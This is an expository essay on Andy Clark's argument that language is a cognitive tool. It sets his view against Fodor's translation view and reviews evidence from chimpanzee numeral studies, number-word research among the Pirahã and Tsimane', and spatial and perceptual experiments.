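# Andy Clark on language as a tool for thinking

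## What Clark claims about language and thought

Andy Clark, a philosopher of mind and cognitive science, argues that language is a tool for thinking as well as a means of communication. In his view, words and sentences change the problems that a brain has to solve, and so change what a person can work out. He published his main early statement of the argument in 1998 and recast it in 2006.

*Magic Words* (1998), Clark's early statement, begins with examples of tools. A slide rule turns a difficult calculation into reading where two marks line up. A map lays out geographical information in a form that suits planning, and a compass supplies information that most people could not get without one. These tools do computational work for their users by generating, storing or transforming information. Clark calls public language (such as English or Swahili, as opposed to any private code in the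 brain) "just such a tool". He does not object to studying language as communication, but he thinks cognitive scientists have been so absorbed in doing so that they have rather neglected its computational role.

But if language is like a slide rule, Clark has to explain which operation it takes over from the thinker. That is much less obvious for words than for a slide rule, and one influential theory holds that words play almost no part in thinking itself.

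### The view Clark opposes

The main proponent of that theory is the philosopher Jerry Fodor. He holds that people think in an inner code, called Mentalese or the "language of thought", and that knowing English means knowing how to pair English expressions with Mentalese ones. On this view, a sentence that someone hears affects her thinking only by activating its Mentalese equivalent. Clark calls this the pure translation view in *Language, embodiment, and the cognitive niche* (2006).

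The philosopher Michael Wheeler (2004) sets out Fodor's argument for the inner code in *Is Language the Ultimate Artefact?* Learning a language means acquiring concepts, and people acquire concepts by framing hypotheses and testing them. A learner must therefore already have some language-like medium in which to frame the hypotheses. If she had learned that medium in the same way, she would have needed an earlier one to learn it, and so on without end, so Fodor concludes that it is innate.

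A translation view doesn't require a belief in Mentalese. In *Material Symbols* (2006), Clark finds another version in Paul Churchland, a philosopher who models thought on artificial neural networks. For Churchland, inner meanings are patterns of activity far richer than any sentence, and words capture only a little of them. Although he and Fodor disagree about how well words fit thoughts, both hold that a word plays no further part in thinking once its content has been conveyed.

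Clark argues against both with the example of a spade. A gardener's arms and spade do different things that together produce the digging, and the gardener's muscles do not contain a copy of what the spade does. He thinks words relate to the brain in a similar way. They always activate inner representations, so the translation picture is partly right, but as physical items they also contribute something that the brain does not need to duplicate.

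### A brain that completes patterns

Clark draws his account of what the brain supplies to this partnership from connectionism, which models thought with networks of simple neuron-like units. Such a network need not follow explicit rules. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until part of a familiar pattern is enough to bring back the whole, much as a few notes bring back a tune. Clark takes this ability, called pattern completion, and closely related abilities to associate and transform patterns to be the brain's basic way of working. He writes that language "complements but does not profoundly alter" this way of working, a phrase that Wheeler makes central.

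Clark compares language to scissors, which let a hand make straight cuts it could never make unaided, partly because their shape fits the hand. Clark holds that language has likewise come to fit the brains that learn it, though through blind selection and without a designer. Wheeler remarks that Clark gives little detail about this process, and he adds some from computer simulations by the linguist Simon Kirby and colleagues. The simulations began with a language in which the structure of the signals had no systematic relation to the structure of their meanings. This language was passed down a line of learners, each of whom met only a small sample of it. Over the generations it acquired regular structure, because a learner can rebuild a regular language without hearing all of it.

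Clark credits Lev Vygotsky and Daniel Dennett as forerunners. In his 1998 chapter, quoted in van Cranenburgh's lecture slides *Language & Thought* (2008), he writes that Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist, "pioneered the idea that language has a profound effect on cognitive development". Vygotsky's themes included the silent speech people use to rehearse the steps of a problem, and action that relies on outside support. Dennett, a philosopher, proposed that speaking affects the speaker as well as the listener. Clark also reads him, tentatively according to Wheeler, as holding that learning a language reprograms the brain, so that a network working in parallel comes to imitate a machine that takes one logical step after another. Clark agrees with Dennett that human brains may differ from chimpanzee brains only in fairly minor ways at birth, but he denies that language then rebuilds them. If he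 is right, much of the intellectual difference between the species comes from the resources available to human brains, such as language.

### Long multiplication

Written arithmetic shows how the partnership is supposed to work. Few people can work out 47 × 86 at a glance. With a pencil, they start with 47 × 6. Six sevens are 42, so they write 2 and carry 4. Six fours are 24, and the carried 4 makes 28, so the paper now shows 282. For 47 × 80, they write a 0, then multiply 7 by 8 (56, so they write 6 and carry 5) and 4 by 8 (32, plus 5 makes 37), which gives 3,760. They write one number under the other and add the columns to get 4,042.

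The person never does anything harder than recall a fact from the times table or add a few digits. These are small, familiar patterns, which a pattern-completing brain handles well. The paper holds 282 while she works on 3,760, and the columns show her which digits to add together. Paper and numerals are scaffolding, meaning structure outside the brain that lets a thinker do what she could not do as easily, or at all, without it.

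The account goes back to *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986), by Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues. "PDP" stands for parallel distributed processing, their name for explaining thought by the activity of many simple units at once. They saw that pen and paper let people turn one hard problem into a series of easy ones and store the intermediate results. Wheeler quotes their remark that "the external environment becomes a key extension to our mind". Clark adopted this explanation for mathematics and extended it to language.

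However, some people can multiply large numbers in their heads, and Wheeler uses this against Clark. Clark thinks they have learned to manipulate a mental model as they once manipulated marks on paper, using the same pattern completion on imagined symbols instead of real ones. Wheeler accepts that the mechanism may be the same. But he argues that a mechanism tuned to written numerals needs something to work on, so without paper there must be inner stand-ins that share the relevant structure of the numerals. Learning arithmetic would then change how the brain represents things, even if it didn't change how the brain computes, and the same would hold for sentences that people rehearse silently. The objection seems sound as far as it goes. Clark partly accommodates it in his 2006 papers by allowing for shallow, image-like inner versions of words and numerals, though he still denies that they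 amount to a fundamentally new style of representation.

### Six ways in which words help

The 1998 chapter lists six ways language contributes to human computation. Van Cranenburgh names them in order, and Wheeler gives everyday examples of most of them, drawn from the parallel discussion in Clark's book *Being There* (1997).

The simplest of these uses is "memory augmentation". A shopping list or a notebook holds more than its owner could reliably remember, and saves her the effort of trying. Clark uses "environmental simplification" to mean that words can make a complicated scene easier to deal with. With a sign on a door, for example, a visitor can read one word instead of working out what is behind it. Some people depend heavily on such aids. *Where Brain, Body and World Collide* (1998) describes people with Alzheimer's disease who went on living in the community although their scores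 on standard tests suggested that they could not. Observers attributed this to their homes, which were full of labels, annotated photographs, diaries and important objects left in plain view.

Clark also describes "coordination and the reduction of on-line deliberation", which is what plans provide. When an e-mail fixes a time and place for a drink, each of the friends who receive it can act without working out again, as the evening approaches, what the others are likely to do. A note to oneself coordinates one person's actions over time in the same way.

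Clark's claim that language helps in "taming path-dependent learning" starts from the idea that what a person can understand depends on what she already understands, so the order in which she meets ideas matters. A pupil who has not grasped multiplication, for example, will get little from a lesson on area. A person working alone may also settle on what Clark calls a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Language lets her pass a half-finished idea to somebody who has learned things in a different order and may need that idea to make progress. Communication can therefore lead people to thoughts that neither would have found alone.

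The fifth item, "attention and resource allocation", covers what people tell themselves while they act. Wheeler imagines a squash player who repeats between shots that she must get back to the "T", the spot at the centre of the court. She already knows this, but the words bring her attention back to it when the game has distracted her.

The last item on Clark's list is "data manipulation and representation", which he illustrates with an academic at work. She rereads old notes and responds with a few fragmentary ideas, which she writes in the margin. She then reorganises these marginal notes on a clean sheet, responds to the result, and repeats the process. Clark thinks she would give her brain too much credit if she attributed the finished argument to it, because the argument developed as she repeatedly wrote things down and responded to them, and because cutting up and moving text put ideas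 side by side that she might never have brought together in her head.

Some of the six are weaker evidence against Fodor than others. A defender of the pure translation view can accept that shopping lists, signs and e-mails are useful, because the reader can translate the words into Mentalese and benefit from them that way. Even the academic's drafts might only be a store of sentences to be translated later. The list makes a good case that language is useful for more than conversation, but Clark needs a stronger claim to show that words take part in thinking as words. He develops that claim over the following years.

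### The cognitive niche

In *Word, Niche and Super-Niche* (2005), Clark adds an idea from biology called niche construction. Many animals alter their surroundings in ways that change the pressures on them and their descendants. Beavers build a dam, for example, and their young inherit both the dam and the changed river. Clark looks for the same loop within a single lifetime of learning. His example is a bartender. Novices inherit a stock of differently shaped glasses and a custom of serving each drink in its own kind of glass. Experts learn to line up the glasses in the order customers called for the drinks, so they can look at the next glass instead of having to remember the next drink.

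In 2006, Clark defined a cognitive niche as a physical structure, built by animals, that transforms a problem in ways that, when successful, help with thinking and reasoning about some subject. His main example is language. The psychologist Steven Pinker uses the same phrase to mean a knowledge-based way of life to which language is an evolved adaptation, like a finch's beak, whereas Clark sees language as something built, like a beaver's dam. In the 2005 paper, Clark acknowledges that such structures sometimes impede thought, and he mentions the default use of the masculine as a linguistic habit that can put whole groups of people at a disadvantage.

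In calling language a physical structure, Clark now says that words and sentences help thought through their physical presence as well as their content, an idea that the 1998 list left in the background. They are material symbols, which people can see, hear or touch (as in Braille). For example, a child learning to cross the road might recite "Look right, look left, look right again." The meaning of the rhyme helps her, but so does the order of its sounds, which matches the order of the movements she has to make. She can follow the spoken sequence before she has mastered the sequence of actions.

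Clark's 2006 paper gives words three roles. They supply simple new targets for attention and learning, as plastic markers do for chimpanzees in one experiment; they form parts of hybrid thoughts, in which a number word combines with non-verbal representations; and they anchor people's thinking about their own thinking. The paper gives less attention than his earlier work to everyday aids to memory and planning, and concentrates on cases in which, if Clark has read them correctly, translating the word and then discarding it would lose something. He thinks words can do all this only for certain kinds of brain. In the introduction to a later chapter, which Man Without Qualities' *The Complex Mind* (2012) reproduces, he warns against supposing that language works in a neural or evolutionary vacuum, and asks what earlier abilities allowed humans to build such structures.

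### Scaffolding and the extended mind

Clark is better known for a bolder thesis, which readers easily confuse with this one. In the same year as "Magic Words", he and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that objects outside the head can literally be parts of a mind (Clark and Chalmers 1998). They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in imagination takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers ask why the physical rotation shouldn't count as thinking if the mental one does. Their principle is that when a part of the world does something we would call cognitive if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

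Clark and Chalmers then extend the point from processes to beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga consults her memory and does the same. Since the notebook serves Otto as memory serves Inga, they conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked up the address.

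The two theses are easily confused, partly because Clark and Chalmers include both long multiplication and language among their examples. But the argument about scaffolding does not depend on the argument about Otto. The person with the pencil reaches 4,042 whether the paper is part of her mind or only an instrument. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the external component lowers performance, just as removing part of the brain would. This shows how much she depends on the paper, but it would be equally true if the paper were only an instrument. The case for extension therefore has to rest on their further claim that similarity of function is what makes a process cognitive. An experiment in which labels or numerals improve performance supports scaffolding without settling whether those aids are part of the mind.

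Clark kept the two theses apart in 1998. In *Where Brain, Body and World Collide* he asks whether people merely use pen and paper or whether the thinking agent really includes them. He grants that normal usage favours the first answer, and says only that the second is less implausible than it looks. Others have accepted one thesis and rejected the other. *The Mind*, a commentary on *Being There*, accepts that the mind is embodied and embedded in its surroundings, and objects only to calling it extended.

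## How labels and number words change a task

In 2006 Clark gave words three roles. Two of them, as targets for attention and as parts of hybrid thoughts, concern single words and numerals. Experimenters have found that such symbols improve performance, but that alone does not refute Fodor, because a chimpanzee or a child might learn a symbol, understand something new as a result, and no longer need the symbol. Clark needs cases in which the symbol's physical form keeps helping, either in front of the thinker or as an inner image.

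### Sheba and the sweets

Clark begins with Sheba, an adult chimpanzee who had learned some numerals. She sees two plates of food and points to one. A second chimpanzee receives that plate and Sheba receives the other. She would get more by pointing to the smaller amount, but she keeps pointing to the larger. When numerals replace the visible food, she points to the smaller number and gets the larger reward.

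Boysen and Hallberg explain in *Primate Numerical Competence* that Boysen's laboratory found this result by accident while trying to study deception. The researchers had expected the chimpanzees to learn the rule easily. They increased the difference between the plates from 1 sweet against 2 to 1 against 4 and then 1 against 6, but the first animal still chose the larger amount on nearly every trial. Her partner, who had collected the larger share for 24 sessions, did no better when the two changed places.

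Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1996), in *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, tested five chimpanzees with number training. The experimenter removed the sweets an animal chose and gave it the others, so the task no longer needed a partner. Over 20 sessions of 16 trials each, they chose the smaller amount only 26 to 31 per cent of the time, where chance was 50 per cent. When numerals replaced the sweets, they chose well from the first trial. Whenever the sweets came back, their scores fell below chance again.

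The numerals could help only because the chimpanzees knew what they stood for. They had first matched one, two or three sweets to cards carrying the same number of magnets, and the researchers had then replaced the magnets with numerals. Sheba went beyond this training when the researchers hid numerals in separate places around the laboratory. She visited each place and then picked out the numeral for the total.

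In Clark's reading, the sight of food sets off a fast routine that takes over the animal's behaviour. A numeral lacks most of the cues that trigger this routine and gives the animal something else to attend to and act on. But the appeal of food may not be the main problem. Boysen and Hallberg report a version in which the chimpanzees chose between heaps of gravel and received sweets as their reward. Two animals did somewhat better than when choosing between sweets, but the group's performance did not differ reliably. The chimpanzees seem drawn to the larger heap whether or not they can eat it. This fits Clark's emphasis on physical form, since a "6" takes up no more room than a "2".

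Small children show a similar effect. In *Beyond the Flesh*, Clark (2005) describes experiments by the psychologist Judy DeLoache. Two- and three-year-olds watched someone hide a toy in a model room, then looked for a real toy hidden in the same place in a real room. They did better with a picture than with a three-dimensional model, and better with the model when it stood behind glass. DeLoache's explanation is that children find it harder to use something as a symbol when they are tempted to play with it.

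Hiding the food doesn't fully explain why numerals help. In *Overcoming response bias using symbolic representations of number by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson (1999) offered a numeral on one side and real sweets on the other. The chimpanzees chose correctly more often than chance, and about as often as with two numerals, even though sweets were in view. The researchers suggest that reading one numeral leads the animal to judge both sides by number. If so, the animal benefits from using the numeral's meaning as well as from its plain appearance.

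Apes can also learn to resist the larger amount without numerals. Vlamings, Uher and Call (2006), in *How the Great Apes Perform on the Reversed Contingency Task*, tested 18 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. Each ape chose between four pieces of fruit and either one piece or none. The fruit was sometimes in open dishes and sometimes under coloured lids whose meaning the ape had learned. At first, the apes as a group chose the smaller amount much less often than chance. By the last ten of 30 sessions, six apes, including two chimpanzees, reliably chose it in every condition, even when they could see the food.

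The lids helped, but only after the first ten sessions, whereas Boysen's chimpanzees improved at once with numerals. Vlamings and colleagues point out that their apes had just spent many sessions learning to pick the colour for the *larger* amount, a habit they then had to break. Even with the lids on, the apes also found choosing between four and none harder than choosing between four and one. They were apparently thinking of the fruit underneath, and a symbol that reminds them of food may bring back some of the temptation.

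Of the animal experiments, these make the best case that physical form matters, because the same amounts lead to different choices when they look different. But someone who thinks symbols are translated into an inner code could reply that the numeral helps by letting Sheba learn the amount without seeing a heap. She could then translate the numeral into that code and do the rest of her thinking there. The results don't show that she keeps using the numeral after reading it.

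### Markers for "same" and "different"

In Clark's second example, chimpanzees have to match relations without the symbols in front of them, so any help the symbols give must come from memory. For example, a chimpanzee might see two identical cups and have to choose the pair that goes with them, either two identical shoes or a bottle and a brush. Cups don't look like shoes, so to choose correctly the chimpanzee has to notice that the objects in both pairs are identical to each other.

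Now suppose she has learned to associate a yellow triangle with pairs of identical things and a red circle with pairs of different things. The cups remind her of the triangle, as do the shoes, while the bottle and brush remind her of the circle. She then only has to match a triangle with a triangle, and chimpanzees can already match simple objects. The markers turn a relation she can already detect into an object she can compare with another object. She doesn't learn to see sameness from them, because she must see that the two cups are alike before she can recall the right marker.

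Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, tested three chimpanzees that had experience with markers but no language training. The chimpanzees' rewards did not depend on choosing correctly, so they could not learn the answers from the rewards. They matched relations as well as Sarah, a chimpanzee with language training and practice at analogies. Earlier researchers had found this ability only in language-trained chimpanzees and attributed it to language. Thompson and colleagues attribute it to experience with arbitrary markers that consistently go with abstract relations.

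Clark acknowledges that the steps with the triangle and the circle are a conjecture about how the chimpanzees solved the task. Nobody observed a chimpanzee recalling a marker. Months of choosing markers for "same" and "different" might instead have taught the animals to notice relations they would otherwise have ignored, in which case they would not need to picture a triangle. The experiment supports the claim that *learning* a symbol changes what an animal can do, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the animal still uses the symbol's form in its thinking afterwards.

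Evidence from baboons challenges the idea that markers are necessary. Christie and Gentner (2014) thought the evidence from other species supported it. Chimpanzees had passed the test in as few as 32 trials, but only after symbol training, and rhesus macaques had failed even after practice at telling same from different. By then, however, Roger Thompson, who had co-written the chimpanzee study, and Joël Fagot had given the task to 29 baboons. The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think* reports that each baboon touched a pair of shapes on a screen and then had to choose between two new pairs. Some learned to match the relation, although it took them thousands of trials.

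The baboons needed long training, so markers might still provide a short cut. Smirnova and colleagues (2015) weaken even this idea in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*. They trained two hooded crows to match items alike in colour, shape or number, and the crows then matched relations without being trained to. Practice at matching had apparently prepared them as markers had prepared the chimpanzees. This is compatible with Clark's view, because he says in a note that abstraction doesn't always, or even typically, require external symbols. But it means that the chimpanzees show only one of the ways animals can acquire the skill.

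### What a redundant label adds

Experimenters can study the effect of labels by varying whether a new category comes with a name, since they can't easily find people without language for comparison. Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007), in *Language Is Not Just for Talking*, asked adults to sort pictures of imaginary aliens into those to approach and those to avoid. Everyone learned after each choice whether it was correct, and some participants were also given a nonsense word for each kind of alien. The feedback alone was enough to learn the categories, but the participants given the words learned faster. Pairing the aliens with a non-verbal attribute instead did not speed up learning.

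Clark had offered an explanation that fits this result. A cook who puts washed vegetables in one place and unwashed ones in another can tell them apart by position, without inspecting each one. He thinks labels group things in the same way, but without anyone moving them. Labels can even group things that can't be gathered into a pile, such as the four corners of a table. On this account, the name gives the learner an extra feature that every alien in a category shares and no other alien has.

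But a non-verbal attribute could also be an extra shared feature, so the comparison suggests that words have some further advantage. Adults have learned over their lives that words go with kinds of things, so a new word may lead them to look for what the things it names have in common. Fodor could allow for this, since it would be an effect of their experience with language. The experiment shows that having the label present improves learning, but not whether the label's sound or appearance matters once the learner knows the category.

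Clark reports computer simulations that come closer to testing the effect of a label's form. As children learn words, they begin to extend a new word for an object, such as a tractor, to things with the same shape, and a new word for a material to things made of the same stuff. Eliana Colunga and Linda Smith trained neural networks on named objects to see when the networks would learn this general pattern. They learned it when the labels were entirely distinct, but not when the labels overlapped.

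Clark uses this to explain why most words sound nothing like what they name. If words resembled their objects, the words for similar objects would also resemble each other, and learners would lose the benefit of distinct labels. He admits that it isn't fully clear why distinct labels help, but suggests that they make it easier to separate categories that look alike. The form of the label clearly affects learning in these simulations, although the labels are only patterns of numbers.

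### Thinking of exactly 98

Clark's boldest claim is that a word can be part of a thought, and his main example is the thought that 98 is one more than 97. On the pure translation view, a person who thinks this has turned the number words into something else, such as symbols in Mentalese. Clark prefers an account by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, in which exact thought about large numbers combines three abilities. People can tell one, two and three things apart, and tell any of these from a larger group. They can also roughly compare larger amounts, distinguishing 8 dots from 16 but not from a number much closer to 8. Dehaene considers both abilities biologically basic. The third, which has to be learned, is the ability to use number words and understand that each one names a different quantity.

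Most people have no mental picture of 98 things that differs from their picture of 97. They know instead that "ninety-eight" names one exact quantity, which comes between 97 and 99 and lies a little under halfway from 1 to 200. Clark proposes that for most people the thought of 98 consists only of the word, or an inner image of it, together with the knowledge that it names one quantity and a rough sense of how large that quantity is. He calls this a hybrid thought. It needs no further inner symbol that stands for 98 in the way that the sense of two stands for two. Dehaene notes that children begin with little more than the word, since for about a year they know that "three" is a number without knowing which one.

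Clark argues that the parts of such a thought can work together without first being translated into a common code. Needing such a translation would bring back the translation view. The brain's two visual pathways seem to represent what a person sees in very different ways, yet they guide her actions together without trouble.

The most telling evidence comes from a study of Russian–English bilinguals. As Clark describes it, Dehaene and colleagues (1999) trained them on a set of sums presented in words in one of the languages. Some questions called for an exact answer, such as choosing between nine and seven for four plus five. Others called only for an estimate, with a choice between eight and three. The researchers then tested the same sums in both languages. People answered the exact sums much faster in the language of their training, but the change of language made no difference when they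 were estimating.

This result is a problem for pure translation, because "four plus five" means the same in Russian as in English. If the bilinguals had stored what they learned in an inner code common to both languages, a change of language should have affected exact sums no more than estimates. They seem to have stored the exact answers with the words, so in this case the form of the symbol matters as well as its meaning. But the result covers only well-practised sums, which people may remember as they remember a line of verse. It doesn't show that they would use words in the same way to work out a new sum.

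Dehaene and colleagues also described a patient with severe damage to the left side of the brain, where most people's language areas lie. The patient could not say whether two plus two was three or four, but reliably preferred either answer to nine. Dehaene and colleagues concluded that exact calculation depends on language. However, Varley and colleagues (2005) reported in *Agrammatic but Numerate* that three patients could calculate despite severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage. The patients could no longer use grammar to work out what a sentence meant, and some also had trouble with number words. All three could still solve even problems with brackets, where the order of the steps depends on the structure of the expression.

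These patients show that an adult can do exact arithmetic without a working grammar, which counts against Dehaene's conclusion in its general form. They are less of a problem for Clark, because they worked with written numerals, which are material symbols just as words are. They had also learned arithmetic before their injuries, so their cases don't show whether someone could acquire exact numbers without number words.

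Evidence on how number words change a task comes from peoples who use few or none. The language of the Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, has no word for any exact quantity, not even for one. In *Number as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank and colleagues (2008) found that Pirahã adults could match a large set of objects exactly while they could see it, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there had been. They concluded that number words are a technology for keeping track of quantities across time and place, and do not change people's underlying sense of number. This is close to Clark's view that language complements the brain's basic abilities. But it also makes number words look like an aid to memory, and Fodor does not object to such aids.

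The Pirahã differ from other peoples in much besides their number words, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of those words. In *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) avoided this problem by comparing people within one society, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, where some adults can count much further than others. They gave 30 Tsimane' adults a simple matching task and estimated the point at which each person stopped matching exactly and began to approximate. That point fell within the person's counting range. Better schooling might improve counting and make people match more carefully, but it would not readily explain why each person's exact matching stopped within their own counting range.

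This makes it hard to treat number words as a minor convenience. Fodor conceded that some arithmetic might use memorised procedures on the symbols of a public language, such as carrying a 2. He added that "nothing essential is lost if you assume that all thought is in Mentalese". But on his account of concept learning, a Tsimane' adult who can count only to 12 must already have the concept of 13 and be unable to use it in the task. It seems simpler to suppose that she lacks the concept because she has not learned to count that far.

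Learning to count might still give a person a lasting inner concept of 13 that no longer needs the word. Frank and colleagues tested something close to this in *Verbal Interference Suppresses Exact Numerical Representation* (2012). They used another task to occupy the verbal abilities of English speakers, who had known their numbers since childhood. The participants then resorted to estimating, as the Pirahã had done, and the interference impaired them most while they were taking in the quantity. This is the closest evidence to direct support for Clark's claim about 98. Fluent counters still seem to need the words, or inner versions of them, when they register an exact number, though perhaps less so once they have it in mind.

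## How sentences steady and direct thought

A sentence can state a whole thought, rather than pick out one quantity as a number word does. Clark thinks that putting thoughts into sentences lets people examine their own thinking. He also thinks sentences keep a line of thought from drifting, an effect he calls anchoring.

### Thoughts that can be examined

Clark argues that putting any thought into words lets people examine it, because a written or spoken sentence is an object they can think about. Suppose a woman who has been irritable all week writes down, "I never finish anything because nobody leaves me alone." She can then ask whether that is true, remember that she finished two things on Tuesday, and cross out "never". She did not need to be thinking about her own thoughts to write the sentence, but writing it allowed her to begin doing so.

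In Clark's account, people put a thought into words before they reflect on it. If reflection had to come first, words couldn't explain how it starts. Clark hopes to explain a group of related abilities this way, including finding the weak points in one's own arguments, training oneself to correct them, and working out the conditions in which one thinks best. He cites the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who suggests that silently rehearsing sentences may be the main way people come to attend to their own thoughts.

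Clark traces the usefulness of sentences for thinking to their use in communication. As Wheeler explains, Clark holds that a shared language has to mean roughly the same thing in different contexts, work whether people hear, see or touch it, and have simple structures that are easy to learn. Such a code also gives a person thinking alone something stable to consider from several sides.

In his 2005 paper, Clark adapts Dennett's story about a chess program that regularly brings its queen out too early. No line of its code tells it to do this; the habit results from many instructions about other things. Clark imagines a human player who notices the same habit in herself after several defeats. Whenever she reaches for the queen, she thinks, "Don't get your queen out early." With practice her play changes, until she no longer needs the sentence. The sentence gave her a way to control the habit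 by naming a pattern spread across many of her decisions.

Some philosophers treat verbal rules of this kind as aids for beginners. Clark replies that as the player improves, she may use other sentences suited to her new level. People also apply the technique to their own minds. For example, someone might resolve not to reopen a difficult decision and repeat the resolution whenever she is tempted. Clark admits that such attempts often fail, and that dwelling on one's faults can make a performance worse.

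Wheeler doubts that reflection strictly requires language. Fodor had argued that even animals such as rats and pigeons may have inner states built from reusable parts, each contributing roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. If that is possible, Wheeler says, a creature without words could have the stable thoughts that language was supposed to make possible. He doesn't suggest that pigeons reflect on their thoughts, since they presumably lack other abilities that reflection needs. He thinks Clark can retreat to the claim that humans did in fact come to reflect through language.

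Some evidence supports this weaker claim for thoughts about other people's thoughts. Clark mentions a proposal that children learn to reason about beliefs through sentences such as "Anna thinks the shop is open", which can be true even if the shop is shut. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, studied deaf users of a new sign language in Nicaragua. Adults who had learned an early form of the language used few signs for mental states and failed a false-belief test that required little language. Those whose language developed over the next two years also improved on the test. The improvement might have come from the new signs, the grammar or the conversations these made possible, but it is hard to explain unless language played some part.

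### Mangroves and the super-niche

In his 1998 chapter, Clark uses the image of a mangrove to question the common assumption that thoughts come first and words grow out of them. Most trees need land to grow on, but a mangrove can help make its own. Its seed can take root in a shallow mudflat under water, and its roots then trap floating soil and debris, which gradually form an island. Several islands may join up and extend the shore.

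Clark suggests that words sometimes gather thoughts as a mangrove gathers land. The tree grows from a floating seed that roots in shallow mud, and its roots trap soil and debris until an island forms. Similarly, a poet who chooses a word for its rhythm may find that the poem now expresses something she had not set out to say. Clark proposes that thinking about thinking may also depend on having words first. The comparison allows for some thought before words, since the seed needs mud to root in.

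By 2005 Clark was calling language a "super-niche" because it is a cognitive niche that lets people deliberately design others. For example, a student who can tell herself "I lose the thread when I read on a screen" can decide to print her reading, and a coach who can describe a fault can invent an exercise to correct it. Beavers inherit and repair their dams, but they don't discuss how to build better ones.

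Fodor could accept much of this, since a reader might still criticise in Mentalese. To show that the words themselves contribute to the thinking, Clark needs to explain what they do for a brain that a translation into Mentalese could not. His answer depends on how unstable he thinks the brain's own states are.

### How a word can hold a thought steady

Clark thinks words act as fixed points that let people return to an idea and lead others to it, though the words' meanings can still shift a little with context. Memories in a neural network are less stable than a sentence saved in a computer file. The same connections store many memories at once, so learning something new can alter old ones, and what the network recalls depends on what it has just been doing. Clark considers this a strength because it lets recall suit the occasion, but someone working through a long argument needs to return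 to the same idea several times.

Clark takes the mechanism from the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, who trained networks to predict the next word in a sentence. Each word leaves the network's units in a pattern of activity that affects how the network responds to the next word. If we picture each possible pattern as a point in space, a sentence traces a path from point to point. A word pushes the network towards a particular region of this space each time it appears, although exactly where the network ends up depends on where it started.

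Elman concluded that words, like other sensory stimuli, "act directly on mental states", and that they are cues to meaning instead of containers for it. Clark adds that people can give themselves these cues. The chess player's warning returns her to roughly the same mental state each time, whatever she has been thinking about in the meantime.

In *Material Symbols*, Clark describes a simulation by Clowes and Morse, the nearest he found to a working model of this. Small neural networks had to move shapes up, down, left or right on a screen in response to command words, and the researchers bred the better networks over many generations. Networks with only an ordinary memory learned slowly and seemed unable to master all four commands, because improving at one made them worse at another. Networks with a separate loop that kept feeding the command back to them managed at least three and often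 all four. Networks that could switch the loop on and off did best. The simulation shows that repeating an instruction can keep a simple system on task, but following four commands is much simpler than using a sentence to examine an argument.

An experiment seemed to show that words play a similar role in human thinking. Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, studied how people find a hidden object after being spun round in a rectangular room with one coloured wall. The room's shape narrows the search to two opposite corners, and only the colour shows which is right. As Clark recounts, very young children searched both corners equally, while older children succeeded if they spontaneously used phrases that combined place and colour. Adults normally succeeded, but failed when they had to repeat speech they heard through headphones. Copying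 a rhythm with their hands, which was at least as demanding, did not impair their search.

The researchers, and later the philosopher Peter Carruthers, concluded that sentences bring together information that the mind otherwise keeps in separate compartments. Clark doubts that the mind is so divided. He suggests that people need some of the words, perhaps unconsciously, to direct their attention to a complicated combination such as "left of the blue wall".

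Later results weaken both explanations. *Is Language Necessary for Human Spatial Reorientation?* (Ratliff and Newcombe, 2008) found that adults could use the coloured wall while repeating speech if they had received explicit instructions beforehand or if the room was larger, and that a spatial task interfered at least as much as the verbal one. Words may still help people notice the combination when nobody has told them what to look for, but people evidently don't need words to use it.

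Clark and the psychologist Gary Lupyan later worked out how words might guide perception. Their paper *Words and the World* (2015) relies on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses and uses any differences to correct itself. What a person perceives depends on both the prediction and the signal, and a strong prediction can make up for a weak signal. Lupyan and Clark propose that words are an unusually precise and flexible way to set these predictions. For example, a person who hears the word "pumpkin" is better prepared to see a pumpkin.

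In *Language Can Boost Otherwise Unseen Objects Into Visual Awareness*, Lupyan and Ward (2013) tested whether hearing a word affects what people see. They showed a picture to one eye and flashing patterns to the other, which usually keeps the picture out of awareness. People were better at detecting the picture if they had just heard the right word for it, and more likely to miss it after a wrong one. They only had to report whether they had seen anything, so they could not succeed just by repeating the word.

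This version of anchoring is broader than the 2006 one, because a word affects what a person perceives as well as what she recalls. It is also better supported by experiment. But it doesn't rule out pure translation, since the word might first activate a Mentalese symbol for pumpkins, which then prepares the visual system. It is harder to reconcile with another of Fodor's theories, that perception is largely unaffected by what a person knows and expects.

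### Thinking without an inner author

Clark suggests giving up the idea of an executive somewhere in the mind that chooses the words that steady a person's thoughts. Such an executive would form a complete thought and then put it into words to store it or pass it on. Little would be left of Clark's argument in that case, because the real thinking would be over before the words arrived.

Clark accepts that people sometimes use silent speech only to remember words they already have, as when they repeat a telephone number. But he compares other silent speech to the writing people do to find out what they think. In both, the thought takes shape partly through the words, and each phrase prompts the next step.

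Clark considers Dennett's alternative to a central executive, which is a crowd of competing processes, none containing the finished thought. Some words become active more or less at random, and they help determine which processes win and what the person ends up saying. Clark doesn't commit to this extreme version, and notes that many arrangements lie between it and full central control.

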